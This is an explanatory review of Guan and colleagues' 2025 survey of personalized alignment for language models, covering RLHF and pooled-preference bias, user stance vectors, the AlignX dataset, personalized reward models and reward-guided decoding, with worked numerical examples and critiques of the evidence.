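# Guan et al.'s 2025 survey of personalized alignment of language models

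## What the survey covers and the problem it addresses

Alignment means adjusting a language model so that it behaves as people want. The usual method, aggregate alignment, collects judgments from many people and trains one model on all of them as if they came from a single person. Personalized alignment adapts a model's behavior to one user's preferences, within limits that all users share. For example, if two users ask what happens after death, the model might give one a biological account of how brain activity stops and the other an answer from Christian scripture.

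Jian Guan, Junfei Wu, Jia-Nan Li, Chuanqi Cheng and Wei Wu use this example to introduce their review of the research, *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025). All five list Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, as an affiliation. Junfei Wu also lists the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Li and Cheng also list Renmin University of China. The preprint appeared in March 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper that July in the *Findings* volume of its annual conference, held in Vienna.

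Search engines, advertisers and recommendation services have long personalized what they show, but they mostly rank items that already exist. A language model has to write its response, and Guan and colleagues want it to do so within limits they call universal values: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### Training from human feedback

The standard method of aggregate alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes in three steps. First, annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the better one in each. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, holds about 170,000 such comparisons.

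Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each response *y* a score *r(y)*. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a probability of winning a comparison:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

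In the last step the engineers train the language model itself to produce responses that score well. Researchers treat the model here as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the new policy π for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before this step. The KL divergence measures the distance between the two policies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimal policy. Neither method uses the annotator's identity.

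### An average of users and a pooled reward

Guan and colleagues connect the two kinds of alignment with one equation. For a context *c*, a response *y* and a user *u*,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{s}}(y|c) = \mathbb{E}_{u}[\pi_{\mathrm{p}}(y|u,c)]$$

Here π_p is the distribution of responses that suits one user, and π_s, the social preference, is the average of these distributions over all users. Guan et al. say that current practice uses π_s as the learning objective.

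Training on pooled comparisons can produce a policy that favors the majority far more than the average of users' preferences does. Suppose 60 of 100 users always want blunt answers and 40 always want answers with caveats. The average of their distributions gives caveats 40% of the time. In their pooled comparisons, blunt answers win 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry fit makes e^r 1.5 times as large for a blunt answer as for one with caveats. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), which raises that ratio to the power 1/β. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, with a reference policy that favors neither style, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and caveats appear 1.7% of the time. At 0.01 they almost never appear. In Slocum and colleagues' own example, with an 80% majority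 and β = 0.1, the model gives the majority's preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

So the equation is a reasonable definition of a population's average taste, but it poorly describes what RLHF optimizes. The difference matters because Guan and colleagues also hold that general alignment homogenizes a model's behavior, and an average over users would keep the variety.

The trained policy also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave caveats 90% of the time, the trained policy in the example would still give them about 13% of the time. This dependence can also work against a minority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a response that the reference policy almost never produces stays absent however many annotators like it. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family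 does not fix this.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, so that engineers can set the variety of the output separately from its closeness to the reference policy. With the right setting, and again a neutral reference, the 40% is restored. Their models performed best somewhere between this proportional setting and standard training. They suggest this is because annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement may be random error, which a majority vote filters out.

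Yet restoring the average would do little for the 100 users. If each user received a random draw from the 60/40 mixture, 52% of responses would match what the recipient wanted, compared with about 60% under the policy that nearly always gives blunt answers. Only a policy that can distinguish between the users can satisfy them all, which is a better argument for personalization than the survey's equation.

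### What pooling computes

With more than two candidate responses, the pooled reward follows a known voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, studied what they call hidden context: anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Who the annotator is would be one case. They proved that the learned scores then rank responses by Borda count,

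$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

where *A* is the set of candidate responses and *p(a,b)* is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers *a* to *b*. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

A Borda count measures how often a response wins, but not how much people gain or lose from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. With invented numbers, if four fifths of customers lose 1 unit of benefit when the grant comes up and the rest gain 20, mentioning it yields an average gain of 3.2 units per customer but wins only 20% of comparisons.

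Pooling avoids this problem when individual users deviate from the average in the same pattern for every response, because the Borda ranking then agrees with the ranking by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. A Borda count also rewards tactical voting, so annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences.

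Their experiment used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments. But the second model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy. The hidden context in this test was the labeling criterion rather than the person, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for harm to any minority of users. As a partial remedy, they trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response. Using that range cautiously cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Guan and colleagues classify this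 method as personalization, although it takes no information about the user as input, so it can show that people disagree about a response but not which people like it.

Later work made the problem with pooling look worse. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the ranking also depends on which pairs the annotators compared, even with unlimited data, and gives an example in which DPO favors medium-length summaries that no type of user strongly likes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled reward as the taste of a "mythical user" and ask how badly real users can fare under it on average. Their answer depends on how sharply people's choices track their true preferences. When each person supplies a single comparison, the share of the attainable average benefit that any method can guarantee falls in inverse proportion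 to that sharpness, and is about a fifth at a sharpness of 10 on their scale. RLHF with a limit on distance from the reference policy does much worse, with a loss that can grow exponentially. These worst-case bounds do not show how far deployed models fall short.

### The case for pooling, and two objections

The classic argument for aggregation comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) restates for AI systems. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function *U_i* can represent them, and that the AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms too. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs about the world, and that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the system. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

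$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that a risk-neutral person who did not know whose life they would lead should give every life the same probability.

Guan and colleagues raise two objections, each in a single clause. Preferences from different value systems are often impossible to compare, and a central objective risks imposing the values of a model's makers on everyone who uses it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which they do not cite, makes the fuller case with many of the same citations. It argues that a person may be unable to rank two options even for themselves, in which case no utility function represents that person's preferences and there is no utility to sum. It also argues that developers' incentives make them unlikely to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, because they answer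 to investors and to the laws of the countries they work in.

Personalization only partly answers these objections. It removes the need to weigh one user's taste in answers against another's, but a single user's preferences may still not form a ranking, and someone must still decide what the universal values require. Harsanyi's theorem does not favor giving everybody the same response, either. A system that maximized the sum of utilities and knew its users would give the 60 their blunt answers and the 40 their caveats. The failure in the example comes from training that leaves the user out, and the survey's table comparing kinds of personalization lists user preferences under general alignment as "Null".

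### The proposed cycle

Guan and colleagues fill that gap with a cycle of three parts. A preference memory stores what the system knows about a user. Personalized generation and rewarding uses that memory to write responses or score them. Alignment through feedback then updates both the memory and the policy as the user or another AI system reacts to the results.

### What kind of review it is

The cycle also organizes the literature, and the paper is best read as an annotated guide to it. Guan and colleagues call their work a systematic review, but they name no databases, search terms, date range or criteria for including a paper, so a reader cannot tell what they missed or left out. In the abstract they promise to evaluate the methods' "effectiveness across various scenarios", but they report no method's performance. Their tables list 23 training datasets, five ways of measuring success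 with the weaknesses of each, and 20 benchmarks, but no benchmark scores. They discuss methods qualitatively, noting for instance that keeping a full copy of a model for every user costs too much. They concede in the limitations section that the field has no standard evaluation, which makes objective comparison hard. Readers who want evidence that a given technique works have to go to the original experiments.

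The abstract also calls the paper the first comprehensive survey of personalized alignment, but at least two surveys of personalized language models were already public. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) covers techniques, datasets, metrics and open problems such as privacy and users with little data. Guan and colleagues cite it but set it aside as concerned with "surface-level preferences", which undersells it, since RLHF is among the techniques it reviews. They do not cite *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before theirs and has personalized alignment as one of its three main headings. Liu and colleagues also wrote that the field lacked a systematic review. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference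 Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) followed in April 2025 and covers almost the same subject as Guan and colleagues' survey. Their claim may hold in a narrower form, since theirs was the first of these four surveys, by about a month, to take personalized alignment as its whole subject.

| Survey | First public | Main divisions | Place of preference alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
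| Zhang and colleagues | November 2024 | Use of the output; granularity (one user, a persona, everyone); technique | One family of techniques |
| Liu and colleagues | February 2025 | Input, model, training objective | The third division |
| Guan and colleagues | March 2025 | Memory, generation and rewarding, feedback | The whole subject |
| Xie and colleagues | April 2025 | Training-time methods, test-time methods, user modeling | The whole subject |

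The two classifications can put the same method in quite different categories. Context steering compares a model's word probabilities with and without a short user profile in the prompt, then amplifies the difference. Liu and colleagues class it as prompting because the profile enters through the input. Guan and colleagues class it as feedback, among methods that use a reward to guide the model's choice of words, although the method as Liu and colleagues describe it needs no reward model.

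## How a user's preferences are collected, stored and inferred

A preference memory can hold a user's explicit and implicit preferences. Explicit preferences are stated likes or dislikes of a named quality, such as brevity. The system has to infer implicit preferences from the user's writing, background or choices. Guan and colleagues start with explicit preferences because these can be converted directly into a score.

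### The stance vector

Take a list of *D* qualities, or dimensions. A user *u* has a stance on each one, a number from -1 (strong dislike) to 1 (strong liking), with 0 for indifference. These numbers form the stance vector **p**. A response *y* in context *c* has a matching list of ratings **r**, one for how much of each quality it shows, and the ratings are the same whoever the reader is. The user's overall judgment is the dot product of the two lists:

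$$R^{u}(y|c) = (\boldsymbol{p}^{u})^{\mathrm{T}}\boldsymbol{r}(y|c) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i^u\, r_i(y|c)$$

Suppose the qualities are technical depth, brevity and warmth. User A's stances are (0.8, -0.2, 0.1) and user B's are (-0.5, 0.7, 0.4). Response 1 is long and technical, with ratings (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), and response 2 is short and friendly, with ratings (0.2, 0.9, 0.6). A's score for response 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 - 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.69.

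| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| User B | -0.27 | 0.77 |
| Average of A and B | 0.21 | 0.405 |

A system that averages the two stance vectors picks response 2, the one A likes less. If both users must get the same response, that choice gives the higher total score. Giving each user their own favorite raises the average score from 0.405 to 0.73.

The averaged choice also depends on how strongly people express themselves. If B had the same tastes but reported every stance at half the strength, B would still prefer response 2, but the average would favor response 1. A personalized system avoids this problem because it ranks responses for each person separately.

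### Where the linear score strains

A user's stance on a quality can change with the situation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a professional tone in technical discussions and empathy in casual ones. The stance can also depend on how a response rates on another quality, as when someone who usually likes short answers wants a long one if it is highly professional. Most existing methods ignore both effects because, according to Guan and colleagues, they are hard to implement. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize personalized reward models for reducing preferences that vary by situation to a small, fixed set of principles.

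Guan and colleagues say in a footnote that the linear form is still enough if one transforms the dimensions appropriately, which is mathematically correct. Suppose a user likes brevity in a shallow answer but dislikes it in a deep one, so that their stance on brevity is 0.5 minus the response's depth rating. If *b* is the brevity rating and *d* is the depth rating, brevity contributes 0.5*b* - *bd* to the score. This becomes linear if one adds a dimension for brevity times depth, on which the user's stance is -1. Context can be included in the same way, through a dimension such as "professional tone in technical discussions" whose rating is zero outside technical discussions.

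But 90 dimensions have 4,005 pairwise products, and the system would have to infer the user's stance on each from the same limited evidence. Users can say whether they like brevity, but few could say how they feel about brevity multiplied by depth. One could even define a dimension as "this user's verdict on the response", and the formula would then fit any preferences. The footnote therefore supports the formula without showing that any particular list of qualities is adequate. It also suggests principal component analysis, which replaces the dimensions with uncorrelated mixtures of them, partly to make them easier to interpret. Uncorrelated dimensions may be easier to fit, but a mixture of brevity and warmth is usually harder to interpret than either quality alone.

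### Inferring stances from indirect evidence

Explicit preferences are scarce, because users may be unwilling to state them, unable to put them into words or unaware of them. Guan and colleagues list three sources of implicit preferences: text that users write, such as posts and chat records; demographic details that they report, such as age and education; and behavior, such as clicks, ratings and choices between responses. In their example, a user with an MBA complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical. The user also prefers practical tips for visiting Japan to a history of the country. The system infers that the user likes practical answers, so it favors an explanation of blockchain as a shared notebook. The survey counts the complaint as implicit evidence even though the user says outright what they dislike, so the line between explicit and implicit preferences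 is not sharp.

To turn such evidence into a stance vector, the designer chooses the dimensions, and the system estimates stances from each piece of evidence and then combines the estimates.

An incomplete list of dimensions limits every later step. If humor is not on the list, the system cannot record a user's taste for it, however much evidence it has. But a longer list requires more evidence about each user.

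Estimation is hard because a single choice reveals so little. If someone picks response 1 over response 2 in the example above, the linear model implies only that

$$0.7\,p_{\text{depth}} - 0.7\,p_{\text{brevity}} - 0.5\,p_{\text{warmth}} > 0$$

Both a user who loves technical depth and one who has no interest in depth but dislikes short answers satisfy this. Only further choices between responses that differ in other ways can distinguish them.

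For the last step, Guan and colleagues say a simple average suffices if context and the other ratings do not matter. But averaging can erase a preference that depends on context. A user who wants depth at work (0.8) and avoids it at home (-0.8) gets an average of zero, the same as a user who does not care about depth.

Preferences that change over time cause a similar error. If 100 examples point to a stance of 0.6 and the user then switches to -0.6, a plain average stays positive until another 100 examples have arrived. Giving recent evidence more weight makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Inductive Reasoning for Personalized Preference Inference from Behavioral Signals*, trained a model called AlignXplore to describe the user's preferences in text and revise that text as new interactions arrive, without rereading the old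 ones. AlignXplore outperformed the model they started from by 15.49% on average. Unlike an average, text can also record that a user wants detailed answers at work and brief ones at home.

A system has little or no data about a new user, which is known as the cold-start problem. If the user's stance vector is all zeros, every response scores zero and the system has no basis for choosing between them. It can use the average user's preferences, which is aggregate alignment, or ask the new user about theirs. Guan and colleagues list building systems that actively explore a user's preferences as a challenge for future work.

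### Real and simulated users in the data

The survey's table of training data lists 13 datasets for universal values and 10 for personalized alignment. Six of those 10 get their feedback from AI systems. COMPO, the largest, has human ratings but identifies 187 communities, so it offers evidence about groups rather than individuals.

Researchers can collect preferences from real people or simulate them. PRISM records real people's ratings of language models' responses and groups them by person, so researchers can test whether some of a person's ratings predict the others. It is small, with 8,010 entries by the survey's count. PersonalLLM uses AI systems to simulate users and supply the ratings. Researchers can query a simulated user as often as they like, but a method that succeeds has learned simulated preferences, which may not resemble any real person's.

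The table lists PersonalLLM as the work of Siah and colleagues, with 10,402 entries and AI ratings, while the survey's table of benchmarks lists it as the work of Zollo and colleagues, with 10,000 entries and no feedback. Both refer to the same paper, whose first two authors are Zollo and Siah. The table also labels kinds of preference inconsistently. GPT-4-LLM and UltraFeedback both consist of AI ratings, but the table classes the first as explicit preferences and the second as behavioral signals. Ratings are behavioral signals by the survey's definition.

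### AlignX

Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to carry out the whole procedure. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, they built a dataset called AlignX and trained models on it. Jian Guan, Jia-Nan Li and Wei Wu also worked on the survey, which cites AlignX in support of simple averaging and as a way to improve benchmarks.

The AlignX dataset describes users' preferences along 90 dimensions, drawn from psychological theories such as the Big Five personality traits, earlier research on alignment and recommendation, and interest tags on social media. A user's stance on each dimension is positive, negative or neutral. The dataset has 1,311,622 examples, 93% of them from the discussion site Reddit. Each example contains a post, two replies, a label showing which reply the user prefers, and a persona, meaning evidence about that user.

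The users are composites. A language model rated Reddit replies on every dimension, and the researchers paired replies with contrasting ratings and designated one of each pair as preferred. They then searched the whole collection for similarly rated replies to other posts, regardless of who wrote them, and presented 16 of these as one user's history. They built a set of 16 past comparisons in much the same way. A language model then compared the two candidate replies and described a person who would prefer the designated one.

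Both training methods apply direct preference optimization to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In-context alignment puts the persona in the prompt and trains the model to respond accordingly. Preference-bridged alignment follows the survey's steps more closely. Another language model labels the stances in each piece of evidence, a simple rule averages them, and Llama trains on a short text listing the non-neutral stances.

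Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% across four benchmarks. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model favors the preferred reply more strongly than the original Llama model does, so guessing would give about 50%. The paper appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 annual meeting, and its abstract in the association's online anthology repeats the 17.06% figure and the 1.3 million examples.

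| Test | Best of three general models | In-context | Preference-bridged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-4 (universal values) | 59.4 | 63.0 | 53.1 |
| PRISM (real people) | 66.9 | 68.2 | 55.9 |
| P-Soups (three new dimensions) | 49.4 | 63.3 | 81.7 |
| AlignX: past replies | 50.8 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| AlignX: past comparisons | 50.1 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| AlignX: description | 51.8 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| AlignX: all three | 51.0 | 75.2 | 71.1 |

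The 17.06 figure is in percentage points. It matches the mean gain over these seven rows if one compares the better of the two AlignX methods in each row with the best general model. Four of the rows come from AlignX's own test set. Weighting the four benchmarks equally gives a mean gain of 14.4 points, and using the in-context method throughout gives 9.8.

The 91.4% is the least informative result. A language model wrote each description after seeing the two replies that the trained model must choose between, so the description reveals much of the answer. The same problem affects a test in which Li and colleagues replaced the inferred stances with "true" ones, which came from comparing the two test replies. Accuracy for the preference-bridged model rose from 71.1% to 91.4%, and they concluded that inference is the main bottleneck. On UF-P-4, where the true stance is a liking for a quality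 such as honesty, the same change brought accuracy to only 64.0%.

With past replies and comparisons, which are closer to what a deployed system would have, the models are right about 60% of the time. With only two past interactions, they are right about 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, though Li and colleagues describe it as robustness to limited data. On PRISM, the only one of the four benchmarks with real individuals, the in-context model gained 1.3 points and the other model fell 11 points below the best general model.

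The AlignX models respond to the persona. When the researchers reversed the preferences in both the past comparisons and the test pair, these models switched their preference in 37% to 61% of cases, compared with 3% to 15% for the general models.

### Choosing what to use from a profile

Even an accurate profile contains much that is irrelevant to a given question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a model does better with a selection from the profile. They used real people's answers to a 57-item questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as achievement and tolerance. They chose 152 people with widely differing profiles from a representative US sample of 959, and used a language model to write 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict.

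For each request, a classifier gives every value *v* a relevance *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the importance *u* of the value to the user, measured against the user's own average:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

This is one term of the survey's dot product, except that *r* describes the request instead of the response. The prompt includes the two values with the highest products and up to two relevant values that the user considers unimportant, which the model should play down.

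Another language model then rated the values expressed in each response, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.372 using the selected values and 0.292 using the full profile. Using age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation together, it was 0.133, compared with 0.131 without personalization. Demographics therefore worked poorly as a source of implicit preferences in this test. AlignX's descriptions, by contrast, scored 91.4%, but although they were called demographic, they were written with access to the answers.

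Selecting values may not fully explain the higher score. The instruction to play down some values also helped, as a test without it showed, and the full-profile prompt had no such instruction. The correlation also covers only the values that the classifier marks as relevant. When 51 people rated how strongly a sample of responses expressed the selected values on a six-point scale, personalized responses scored 0.19 points higher than unpersonalized ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether responses express a user's values, not whether the user would like them better.

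*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects from profiles written as ordinary text. Wei Wu is again a co-author. Its system, AlignXada, uses one language model to rewrite the profile for a particular task, following written instructions. A second model revises the instructions based on how well the rewritten profiles worked on 20 examples. After five rounds, the system keeps the instructions that did best on separate examples, without changing any model's parameters.

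The tests covered 13 tasks, including writing emails and ranking products, with three models. The rewritten profiles were 22.8% as long as the originals on average. They improved results in 33 of the 39 combinations of task and model, with a mean gain of 3.82 points over all 39. Much of that gain came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which improved by 7.00 points, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini each improved by a little over 2. A keyword search that extracted passages of similar total length lowered scores by 3.46 points, perhaps because it separated preferences that only make sense together.

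The test profiles merged the histories of users from two datasets, which added irrelevant material for AlignXada to remove. Qwen3-8B gained 2.27 points on the merged profiles, compared with 1.30 and 1.69 on the two datasets separately.

An audit of one of the datasets found a larger loss earlier, when Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized each user's history into a profile. These original profiles contained only 34.0% of the preference evidence needed for the test questions. The rewritten profiles contained 30.2%, so even a perfect rewriter would have kept only 3.8 percentage points more.

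## Personalized reward models and ways to steer the output

Guan and colleagues distinguish four places to put a record of a user's preferences so that it reaches a model. Each can be used with either the model that writes responses or a reward model that scores them.

| Place | How it works | Main cost or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The system adds the user's messages, profile or stated preferences to the input | Histories grow long, so the system must select or condense them |
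| Encoded vector | An encoder compresses the user's data into a list of numbers that feeds into the model | Compression saves computation but can lose detail |
| Parameters | Training changes the whole model, or adds an adapter, a small module with under 1% as many parameters | A full copy per user costs too much, and either version can overfit to scarce data or lose general abilities |
| Agent workflow | Several language-model calls divide up the task, look up information and adapt the steps to the user | The chain is hard to optimize as a whole and needs far more computation |

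The survey's categories overlap. For example, it lists PReF, a reward model explained below, under encoded vectors, although PReF involves training a few parameters for each user.

### Personalized reward models

The most direct approach is to fit a separate reward model to each person's comparisons. But reward models typically need thousands of comparisons (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*), and few users would supply that many. Other methods therefore learn most of the model from everyone's data and only a small part from each user's.

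Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed VPL, which describes each user by a latent variable *z*, a list of numbers that the system infers but never observes. An encoder reads several comparisons *C_u* by one user and returns a probability distribution *q* over *z*. The reward model takes *z* as an extra input when it scores a response. Training adjusts both parts to maximize

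$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|C_u)}[\log P(a \succ b \,|\, z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|C_u)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term is high when the reward model predicts the user's choices well. The second penalizes the encoder for moving away from a default distribution *p*, so the encoder should move away only when the user's comparisons justify it. VPL also has to put users' rewards on a common scale, because comparisons reveal differences in score but not how much a point means to each user. Large mismatches in scale make it harder to train one policy on everyone's rewards.

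Poddar and colleagues report that VPL outperformed pooled methods by 10% to 25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences. But it can fail when data are scarce. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a powerful reward model may learn to ignore *z*, which turns VPL back into a single pooled reward model. To prevent this, they create fictitious annotators who make the opposite choices to the real ones and use them to guide the encoder.

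PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, gives every user the same features φ and each user *u* a short weight vector λ_u:

$$r_u(x,y) = \lambda_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_u^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

This is the same dot product as in the stance-vector example, except that a neural network learns the features from comparisons, so no designer has to name them. Training starts from a table of choices with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of smaller ones, gives a first guess at the weights and features, and a Bradley-Terry fit refines both. Without that first guess, results vary widely between runs because training can settle on many poor combinations of weights and features.

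Many combinations of features and weights also fit equally well. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it doesn't change any prediction, and neither does replacing two features with suitable mixtures of them and adjusting the weights to match. So a learned feature may not match anything a user would recognize, such as brevity.

For a new user, PReF keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights λ_u, using ordinary logistic regression. It has the user choose between the two responses for which its prediction could be furthest off, updates the weights and repeats. Shenfeld and colleagues needed only 10 to 20 answers per user. In their test with real people, the personalized responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

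Two similar methods restrict the weights. LoRe (Bose et al., 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so it can represent a dislike only if one of the shared features already rewards the opposite quality. *PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype users, with weights that also add up to 1.

### How varied the users must be

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when a system can learn such shared features efficiently. Kang measures total regret, which is how far the recommended responses fall short of the user's best one, summed over all interactions. If users' weights vary enough to expose any error in the features that would change some user's best response, a simple learner that always acts on its latest estimate keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total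 regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

Users are diverse enough if their weight vectors together span the feature space. If depth and warmth were the only features, two users who weighted them in different proportions would be enough. If every user gave both the same weight, the comparisons would reveal only their sum.

The negative half of the theorem may never apply. Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats the second-best by a fixed margin, and that the candidate models form a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its limits). Two candidates that give nearly the same scores for every user must then recommend the same responses, which seems to rule out the case where the diversity condition fails. Indeed, Kang's result for learning from a fixed dataset doesn't need that condition. The theorem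 also covers only a fixed group of users, so it doesn't estimate how many questions a new user must answer. Kang tested it only in simulations.

### Changing behavior through training

Once a system can score responses for a user, it can train an adapter to produce responses that score well. This requires training and storing a separate adapter for every user.

Personalized Soups, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids training for each user. Engineers train a separate model for each of several objectives, such as a level of expertise or writing style, and then average the models' parameters to suit a user. Adding an objective means training one more model, however many users there are. But a model's output does not change in proportion to its parameters, so averaging two good models may not produce a good compromise.

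Another option is to train one policy that takes the objectives' weights as an input. The policy trains on many combinations of weights so that it can respond to a new combination without further training. VPL's policy is similar but takes *z* instead of the weights.

Researchers describe the compromises between objectives with a Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Suppose three responses are rated (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) for depth and brevity. All three are on the frontier, but no weighted sum with positive weights ranks the middle response first. The other two average 0.55 on both qualities, so at least one of them always scores higher. A linear score on these two features therefore can't represent the preferences of a user who wants a balance.

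Multi-objective training usually starts with known objectives, a reward model for each, and often a given set of weights. The remaining problem is to find the best compromise between the objectives. Personalized alignment must also learn the user's weights, and sometimes the objectives themselves, from limited feedback.

### Changing behavior while the model writes

Reward-guided decoding leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its choice of each word. The system takes the model's most likely candidates for the next word *v* and picks the one with the highest

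$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi(v\,|\,x, y_{<t}) + \gamma\, r_u(v\,|\,x, y_{<t})$$

where *y_{<t}* is the text so far and γ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose an email could begin with "Hi", at a probability of 0.6, or "Dear", at 0.2, and the user's reward model scores them 0 and 1. "Hi" wins at γ = 1, with -0.51 against -0.61. At γ = 2, "Dear" wins with 0.39. A low γ has little effect, while a high one can push the model into unnatural text. The method also requires scores for unfinished responses, although reward models usually learn from complete ones.

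Alternatively, the system can run several models, each trained for one objective, and mix their predictions. There is a good argument for adding up their log probabilities with the user's weights. The optimal RLHF policy for objective *i* is proportional to π_ref e^(r_i/β). If the weights *w_i* add up to 1, the weighted product of these policies is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}$$

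which is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. This holds for whole responses, so mixing word by word is only an approximation, and the system has to run every model at each step.

### From accurate scores to better responses

Most papers on personalized reward models judge them by how often they pick the response a user preferred. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether that accuracy carries over to behavior. They compared personalized reward models, including VPL, PReF, LoRe and PAL, with pooled ones on three datasets:

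- TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, with users who differ in a single two-way preference about style. The test covered 31 new users with 100 comparisons each.
- PRISM, the collection of real people's ratings, has 139 new users with an average of only 14.5 comparisons each.
- Pref-LaMP, which Rezk and colleagues built, asks for titles of research papers, so they could compare the output with the title the author chose. It has 126 new users with about 49 comparisons each.

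They measured both the accuracy of the reward models and policy accuracy, the share of pairs in which the full decoding score ranks the preferred response higher. They ranked the methods by each measure and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. Tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the size of the language model. These estimates are rough because each comparison involved only eight methods, but they give little reason to choose a reward model by its accuracy alone.

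On PRISM, a pooled reward model also beat every personalized one, with 77.9% accuracy against 74.3% for PReF, the best of them. Those figures use one test comparison per user, and on the full test set the lead shrinks, with 64.5% against 62.7%. PReF may do worse here because it works best when many users judge the same pairs, which PRISM's users did not. According to Rezk and colleagues, the original PReF experiments made up for the missing judgments with simulated ones from GPT-4o-mini. They also say that LoRe's public code does not reproduce its published results on PRISM.

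LoRe did succeed on TL;DR, where it reached a policy accuracy of about 81% at all three model sizes, while the unguided language models scored 62% to 65% and the pooled reward model no more than about 60%. So a learned reward can steer a model toward a user's preference, at least when users differ in one simple way. In the version of TL;DR that Chen and colleagues used, most users want longer summaries and the rest want shorter ones. With only ten comparisons per new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices there.

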